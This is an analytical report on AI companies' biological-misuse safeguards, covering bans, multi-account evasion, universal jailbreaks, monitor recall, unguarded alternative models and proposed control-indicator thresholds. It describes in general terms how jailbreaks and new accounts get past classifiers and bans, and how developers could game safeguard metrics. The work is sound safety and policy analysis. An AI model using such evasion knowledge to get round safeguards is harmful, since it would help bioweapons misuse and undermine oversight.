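OpenAI disclosed that users of ChatGPT agent could briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even if the system then blocked the final answer. OpenAI expected these fragments to contain too little detail to do much harm, but did not report how often they appeared. It left this leak off its list of remaining risks for GPT-5 and did not say there whether the leak had been fixed.

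Reported cases now support the concern about skilled users. In September 2026, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientific researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. The two accounts differ on how far the work had gone and what it was for. If the users were researchers, a study of novices is the wrong evidence for judging how much the models could help them. Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusually notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

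### One person with several accounts

Account bans are an important part of OpenAI's case, and their value depends on what a banned user does next. OpenAI lists multi-account abuse and repeat offending among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It says it has measures to stop one person from using several accounts, but doesn't describe them or report how often they work.

In his ailabwatch review, Stein-Perlman is skeptical of both main parts of OpenAI's case. He says its "shakiest" assumption is that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. He also doubts that bans will work, because he expects banned users to open other accounts.

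Later evidence partly supports his first objection. UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards after OpenAI had patched seven earlier universal attacks. But AISI had access that ordinary users lack, so this doesn't show that many people could do the same. His second objection is a prediction, and he offers no more data for it than OpenAI does for its countermeasures.

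How much a ban achieves depends on how many useful answers the attacker gets first. Suppose a project requires 60 answers. The attacker needs six accounts if OpenAI bans each one after ten answers, but 30 if it bans each one after two. Opening 30 accounts without OpenAI linking them should be much harder. A universal jailbreak makes bans less effective because the attacker can reuse it from the next account.

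Some banned users try to return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one that did, an influence operation probably based in Russia. OpenAI can therefore catch some returning users, but its reports don't include the ones it misses. OpenAI banned every active red-teamer in its two-day enforcement test. It could then have asked them to come back under new accounts and counted the answers they got before it banned them again.

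Stein-Perlman is not especially worried about misuse through the API. He thinks the problem is relatively easy to solve, and that everyone will recognize the danger before it becomes existential. He rates OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's.

### Customers behind developers and partners

A dangerous question sent through the API may come from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. OpenAI says that it has automated and manual ways to tell them apart, and that its red-teaming validated this system. But the published API tests measured whether people could get forbidden information, not how often OpenAI correctly identifies who asked. Blaming an innocent developer may cut off many legitimate users, and blaming the wrong customer lets the attacker continue.

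The field that identifies end users is optional at first, and developers supply the identifiers, so they are much less useful when the developer is the attacker. OpenAI may ask developers for payment or identity information, which should make repeated sign-ups harder, but it gives no figure for how many developers it checks.

Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their clouds. Anthropic's policy requires it to document how models hosted by partners meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic says it has done so internally but does not share the details, for confidentiality reasons. Its regular tests with identical prompts can show whether the safeguards block the same content on every platform, but not whether Anthropic can trace a suspicious customer on a partner's cloud or how quickly it can ban one. Publishing figures for either, averaged across partners, would not obviously help an attacker.

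### Turning to another model

Even a perfect safeguard protects only the model it is attached to, and the same company may offer another model without it. OpenAI's biology monitoring covers gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not the faster gpt-5-main or the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano. Anthropic likewise released Claude Sonnet 4 without the ASL-3 measures. Guarding only the most capable models is reasonable if the others give much less help with biological misuse.

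The score for unguarded help, *H*, and the score with the guarded model, *G*, can be extended to include this choice. If *S* is the score a person achieves with the best unguarded alternative, then

reduction due to the safeguards = *H* − max(*G*, *S*)

In the planning test of Claude Opus 4, participants averaged 25% with the internet alone and 63% with the model without safeguards. A perfect safeguard would remove this 38-point gain if no alternative were available. If an attacker could score 55% with another model, the same safeguard would lower the attacker's score by only 8 points.

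Alternative models from other developers vary in how well they are guarded. When Anthropic introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it wrote that "some companies" had added biological-weapons classifiers similar to its own, which implies that others had not.

Open-weight models are even harder to control because anyone can download them and train them further. In August 2025, the same month as the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss. In the accompanying paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained the larger model, with access to web browsing, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. It still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High level. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but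 did not substantially advance them.

This was a much harder test than asking the released model dangerous questions, because it assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI said that its models before ChatGPT agent were on the edge of High, and Stein-Perlman noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. In his view, OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not provide meaningful uplift.

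Open-weight models also seem to catch up with closed ones quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate concerns general capability, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. In 2026, after a security incident involving its own agents, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match its models' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. If biology follows the same pattern, safeguards on a closed model mainly delay misuse.

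OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding that the operations it disrupted used more than one model, although its examples did not involve biology. A person could get general explanations from a well-guarded model and the details from an unguarded one, and neither developer would see the whole project.

Developers can also base how strict they are on what alternatives are available. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought this line foreshadowed a race to the bottom. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since strict safeguards burden legitimate biologists and achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it could also give one company a reason to weaken its safeguards when another's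 are weak.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report considers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. Both are necessary because, if several developers offered the same unguarded help, each could truthfully say that its own model added almost no risk, even though an attacker could get that help from any of them.

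## Whether the figures could serve as control indicators

A key control indicator (KCI) needs a threshold as well as a measurement, because its purpose is to show whether safeguards are good enough for a model of a given capability. Anthropic and OpenAI published many measurements with their 2025 launches but hardly any thresholds. Developers could set thresholds for some of these measurements fairly easily, but others would make poor targets at any threshold.

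### What a control indicator has to do

Campos and colleagues derive the threshold from a risk tolerance, which they would prefer regulators to set through a democratic process. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator sets a risk tolerance for AI, so Campos and colleagues ask developers to state their own and consult the public about it.

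The developer then builds a risk model, which breaks the path from a model's capability to the harm into steps and gives each step a probability. Experts estimate the probabilities, ideally from measurements. The model shows how much risk there would be without safeguards, and therefore how much the safeguards have to remove:

share of risk to remove = 1 − (tolerance / risk without safeguards)

The table uses an invented tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

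| Yearly risk without safeguards | Share the safeguards must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

The required threshold depends heavily on the risk without safeguards, which neither company could estimate with confidence in 2025.

Campos and colleagues also want a KCI to express the combined effect of all the safeguards as one number, so that a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. A figure for a single layer, such as a classifier's recall, doesn't measure that combined effect on its own.

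The jailbreak benchmark score, one of their two examples for deployed models, resembles the fixed-set tests that both companies ran. The other example is a monthly count of jailbroken API interactions, which neither company published. This count describes real use but includes only the jailbreaks that the developer detects. Suppose attackers get 80 harmful answers in a month and the developer's monitoring finds half of them, for a count of 40. If the developer then cuts back on monitoring and finds only a quarter, the count drops to 20 although attackers still get 80 answers.

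A developer could correct for this by planting known jailbreaks in its traffic, measuring what share the monitoring finds, and dividing the count by that share. Counting accounts that received, say, more than ten harmful answers would also help, because a count of interactions treats 60 answers to one person the same as one answer to each of 60 people. The first case is much closer to the attacker both companies worry about.

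### Seven candidates

Campos and colleagues recommend setting thresholds before the final training run, monitoring KCIs after launch, and letting independent parties vet and repeat the tests. These recommendations, together with the need for a risk model, suggest most of the following criteria for a usable indicator:

- The developer measures it on the version that the public uses.
- The developer fixes the threshold before seeing the result.
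- The developer can repeat the measurement while the model is in use.
- Outsiders can check it.
- The developer can't easily improve the figure without improving the protection.
- A risk model connects it to harm.

This report adds resistance to gaming to the criteria from Campos and colleagues, because any number that could delay a product launch needs it. The table applies the criteria to seven kinds of figure, based on what the companies and government testers had published about the 2025 safeguards.

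| Candidate | Launched version? | Preset threshold? | Repeatable in use? | Outside check? | Hard to game? | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on a fixed set | Release candidates | No | Yes | No | No | Weak |
| Monitor recall | Pre-launch test, reprinted for GPT-5 | For the topical classifier only | Yes | No | No | Weak |
| Expert hours per universal jailbreak | Only for unnamed systems | No | Slowly | Yes, by UK AISI | Partly | Moderate |
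| Rubric score of the best jailbreak | No | No | Yes, through a bounty | No | Partly | Moderate |
| Uplift left under safeguards | Pre-launch version at OpenAI | A benchmark effect size at OpenAI | No | No | Mostly | Strongest |
| Repair time | No, a replay of old attacks | An estimate | Yes | No | Partly | Moderate |
| Share of days with a public jailbreak | Yes | A forecast | Yes | Possible | Mostly | Moderate |

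No candidate meets every criterion. Attack success on a fixed set and monitor recall are the easiest to repeat, so they are well suited to catching an update that accidentally weakens the safeguards. They are much less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because safeguards can score well on average and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

Expert hours have the best outside check, since UK AISI measures them itself. But a high threshold would take a lot of testing time to verify. By the calculation used above for contests, testers would have to work for about 300 hours without success to show that experts need more than 100 hours on average. For a threshold of 1,000 hours, they would need about 3,000 hours, which is nearly a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and they would have to start again after a major change to the safeguards.

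Unlike an average, the rubric score of the best jailbreak describes the worst known case. A developer might require that no universal jailbreak elicit more than half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. The scores from Anthropic's public demo can't show whether its safeguards would have met such a limit, because contestants usually stopped once they reached the pass mark. The highest score also tends to rise with more searching, so a developer that hires many attackers will look worse than one that hires few. The limit would therefore need to include a minimum number of hours of attack.

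Uplift is the closest of the seven to actual harm, but a trial takes too long to repeat every time the safeguards change. Three groups of 45 novices working for 16 hours each would take 2,160 hours, before any grading. Such a trial is probably best used to calibrate a quicker measure, such as rubric scores. Researchers could give different groups jailbreaks that preserve 30%, 60% and 90% of the model's detail, and find out at which level the novices begin to write better plans. A limit on rubric scores would then have some basis in what people can do with the answers, and the developer could check the scores every week.

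Repair time and the share of days with a public jailbreak measure how the safeguards perform after launch. A developer could set limits on these figures now, without another trial, but would have to choose the limits by judgment.

### Anthropic's argument against a number

Anthropic considered a quantitative target and rejected it. It argued that nobody has established empirically how likely AI is to help someone obtain and use a biological weapon, and that the risk can't be estimated from "solid real-world statistics". Without such an estimate, it isn't feasible to calculate how robust the safeguards must be. Anthropic instead read its policy as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It rejected stricter readings, which would require it to guard against every path or stop every attack, as out of proportion to their benefits.

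The argument is strong against a threshold derived from a risk tolerance. In the first table above, the required protection ranges from 0% to 99% depending on the estimated risk without safeguards, and Anthropic could not rule out any of those estimates. A precise target based on a guess could also make people overconfident.

The argument is weaker against thresholds in general. Although a limit chosen by judgment can't show that the risk is tolerable, developers can use it to check whether safeguards are performing worse than they assumed when they decided to launch. If Anthropic had set a limit on repair time, for example, readers would know whether the slow repairs it acknowledged in February 2026 exceeded that limit.

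Anthropic's own policy seems to require something of this kind, as it calls on the company to specify in advance "empirical evidence that would show the system is operating within the accepted risk range". For this requirement, Anthropic refers readers to a list of seven things it will monitor, including public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of active bounty participants. The list doesn't specify which findings would count as that evidence. The possible responses have similarly loose triggers, such as "excessive public exploits" or "minimal effort required to jailbreak models", and Anthropic describes them as illustrations, not commitments.

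Anthropic's expectation that highly effective public jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in 5 to 10 is the nearest thing to a threshold. This frequency is measurable, and Anthropic stated its expectation before launch. If such jailbreaks are available "far more frequently", Anthropic thinks it would very likely notice and consider costly measures. To serve as a control indicator, the expectation would need only a single number in place of the range and a statement of what Anthropic will do if that number is exceeded.

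Anthropic had a numerical target for false alarms but none for how often its safeguards could fail to stop an attacker. A practical reason for the difference is that a developer can count blocked conversations in ordinary traffic but has to search for successful attacks.

### The thresholds OpenAI did set

OpenAI's minimum recall of 95% for its topical classifier is a preset threshold for a safeguard that the company later deployed.

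OpenAI does not explain why it set the classifier's minimum recall at 95% rather than 90% or 99%, or link the number to any tolerance. At 95% recall, one biology item in 20 never reaches the reasoning monitor. How much this matters depends on how many of the missed items are dangerous and on whether an attacker can learn to write requests that the classifier regularly misses. For an attacker who can, recall is close to zero, whatever the average on ordinary traffic. OpenAI published no minimum for the reasoning monitor, so there is no threshold to judge its 83.8% recall against.

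OpenAI set two other numbers in advance. It designed its novice trial around an effect size of 0.6 but did not say that a larger effect would have stopped the launch. It also had internal thresholds for how dangerous a red-teamer's submission had to be to require action, but has not disclosed them.

The decision to launch ChatGPT agent depended on a judgment by OpenAI's safety advisers that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as OpenAI's framework requires. OpenAI supports this conclusion by arguing that universal jailbreaks will be hard to find, that people who try to find them may lose their accounts, and that it can respond when jailbreaks become public. Each of these claims could be quantified, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for any of them.

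### How the companies' policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it addresses it moderately well but with important gaps. The table shows the criteria most relevant to control indicators.

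| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment KCIs in words | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Deployment KCIs in numbers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Deployment KCIs, combined | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Security KCIs in numbers | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Risk model showing that the thresholds keep risk within tolerance | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Risk tolerance as probability times severity | 0% | 0% | 0% |

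OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on qualitative description because it distinguishes three aims for its misuse safeguards: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and limiting access to trusted users. Anthropic loses points because it described a target for ASL-3 but none for the next level up. The two companies tie for the highest score on numerical targets, though that score is close to the bottom of the scale. No company had committed to a threshold such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

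Google DeepMind has the best score for security, and it ties its capability levels to a scale of security levels published by the research organization RAND. Misuse safeguards seem to have no equivalent public scale, which probably explains part of the gap. A company that wants a numerical limit on jailbreaks has to define both the unit of measurement and the limit itself.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the policies, so Anthropic's forecast and OpenAI's minimum recall, which appear in launch documents, earned no credit. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which was replaced in February 2026. Their criteria come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. The scores therefore measure how far the policies fall short of that framework, which Stelling and colleagues call an aspirational benchmark, but they aren't independent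 evidence that the framework is the right standard.

Laws now refer to developers' safety frameworks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, some of which resemble those Stelling and colleagues used. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

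Fining developers for breaking their own policies could discourage them from setting numerical targets. A court can easily tell whether a developer exceeded a limit of 36 days a year, but would struggle to decide whether its obstacles were "significant". A cautious lawyer would therefore advise leaving the number out. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to state a limit. The EU's arrangement might also help, because a company could give the AI Office figures it has good reasons not to publish.

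### Deriving a threshold through a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The term comes from older industries, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the UK Ministry of Defence's definition to AI misuse. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do harm if it lacks a dangerous capability, but once the model may have that capability, the argument has to depend on the safeguards.

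*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Three of its six authors were at UK AISI, and the paper follows the institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. Under those principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, then describes the safeguards, gathers and assesses evidence about them, and assembles the evidence into a case.

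In the example, the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the project. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each obtains for a given amount of work. The developer doesn't ban their accounts but tells them when it would have, and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. OpenAI switched bans off for UK AISI's tests. The example's method is better because its result includes the delay a ban would cause.

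The developer then converts hours into risk:

yearly risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who works for time *t*. The developer estimates the risk with the guarded model and subtracts the risk with no model. The developer models the safeguards as a delay. An attacker who gets past them has the same chance of success as one with an unguarded model, but reaches it later by however long the evasion took.

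To illustrate what this means for the hours that contests report, suppose a project takes 60 eight-hour days with an unguarded model and requires one request a day.

| What the safeguards cost the attacker | Extra work | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| One universal jailbreak, found in 50 hours | 50 hours | 66 days |
| A new trick for each request, at 5 hours each | 300 hours | 98 days |

The successful contestants in Anthropic's demo needed 50 hours on average, or about six eight-hour days. Added to a 60-day project, that delay would deter only attackers who would give up between day 60 and day 66. A novice would probably need far longer than those contestants, or never succeed, and bans would add to the effort. But the example shows that a large number of hours may be a small part of a project that lasts for months.

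Clymer and colleagues also simulate how fast a developer has to react when a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because attackers need time to make use of the model. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help. Anthropic published no such calculation to support its own 30-day limit for correcting changes that could weaken its safety argument.

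This method links a safeguard test to a tolerance, which the 2025 figures do not do. Its main weakness, which Anthropic identified, is that it relies on expert judgment for the number of attempts, the damage, and the time that attackers are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the experts' estimates of attempts and damage could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimated risk could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Cautious assumptions would keep the estimate from being too low, but they could also cause false alarms that burden developers needlessly.

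A relative target would remove some of this uncertainty. The number of attempts and the damage scale the risk equally with and without safeguards, so they cancel in the ratio of the two risks. A developer could therefore commit to removing at least 90% of the risk that its unguarded model would add, without knowing how many people will try to build a weapon or how many would die. It would still need to estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time and how long attackers persist. Meeting the target also wouldn't show that the remaining 10% is acceptable. But a relative target answers part of Anthropic's objection because it doesn't require real-world statistics on attacks.

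### A limit on days of exposure

Anthropic's forecast is the easiest of the published figures to turn into a working limit. Suppose each public jailbreak stays open for five days and no two overlap. A limit of one day in 5 with an open jailbreak then allows a new one every 25 days, or about 15 a year. A limit of one day in 10 allows one every 50 days, or about 7 a year.

To check the limit, the developer would have to log several things about each jailbreak:

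- when it became public, when the developer learned of it, and when the repair was working on every platform that offers the model
- how many questions from a fixed set it answered, and with how much of a helpful-only model's detail, since only highly effective universal jailbreaks count

The next table is an invented 90-day log. Each jailbreak is open from the day it becomes public until the day before the repair.

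| Jailbreak | Public | Developer learns | Repaired | Days open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 10 | Day 12 | Day 15 | 5 |
| B | Day 40 | Day 41 | Day 45 | 5 |
| C | Day 43 | Day 49 | Day 52 | 9 |

B and C overlap by two days, so at least one jailbreak was available on 17 days, or 19% of the period. That is just within a limit of one day in 5 but nearly twice a limit of one day in 10, so a range can't serve as a threshold. The choice of when to start counting matters almost as much. If the developer counts only from the day it learned of each jailbreak, the total falls to 10 days, or 11%.

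The length of the review period also affects the result. Suppose jailbreaks appear at random, on average once every 50 days, and each stays open for five days. The true exposure is then one day in 10, half the looser limit of one day in 5. But in about 11% of 90-day periods, chance alone would produce four or more jailbreaks, which would exceed that limit if they didn't overlap. Over a full year, the chance of a false alarm is below 1%. A year is a long time to wait if the safeguards have failed, so a developer might investigate whenever a quarter exceeds the limit but declare a breach only if the full year does.

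A share of days also doesn't show whether the days are consecutive. One day in 10 is about 36 days a year, which could be 36 separate days or five weeks without a break. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues suggests that five unbroken weeks would help an attacker with a long project much more. The developer could address this by also limiting the longest single exposure, for example to two weeks.

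Even with these additions, the indicator covers only public jailbreaks. Based on what Anthropic knew, it would have been zero for the first nine months of Claude Opus 4, even though private jailbreaks were fixed slowly and the contractor platforms lacked classifiers. A limit on exposure would therefore need to be combined with a limit on repair time for privately reported jailbreaks and a record of the share of all traffic that the classifiers screened.

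### Tuning to the target

A developer that publishes a target has a reason to meet it in the easiest way, which may do little for safety. Benchmark scores are the most vulnerable to this. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a guard that each stop 95% of attacks overall, and tests them all on the same 500 prompts. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 97% by luck, and the developer will naturally choose it. On new prompts, that version would score about 95%. Training on prompts that resemble the test would inflate the score further.

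Clymer and colleagues guard against this by having their hypothetical developer keep the red team's prompts out of the safeguards' training data, except when the developer fixes a vulnerability as it would in normal use. A developer can also publish the threshold and keep the prompts secret, or let an outside body such as UK AISI write new ones for each test. Neither step would give an attacker useful information.

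It is harder to tune a safeguard to measures that depend on live attackers, but a developer that must report few jailbreaks can improve its figure by cutting its bounty rewards, inviting weaker participants or stopping the search. Any limit on the number of jailbreaks therefore needs a matching minimum for the effort spent on finding them. A developer could also improve its rubric scores and exposure days by narrowing its definition of "universal" or "highly effective" after an embarrassing result. Fixing the definitions in advance and letting outsiders grade the disputed cases would prevent most of this.

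A developer can also meet almost any robustness target by blocking more requests of every kind, so the target should come with a limit on wrongly blocked questions, measured on requests from working biologists.

Developers may tune their safeguards to a fixed public benchmark, which is a good reason not to make one the only target. That risk is a much weaker reason to have no target, because developers already tune their safeguards to internal tests. When a test has no published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the developer met its own standard or lowered it to fit the result.
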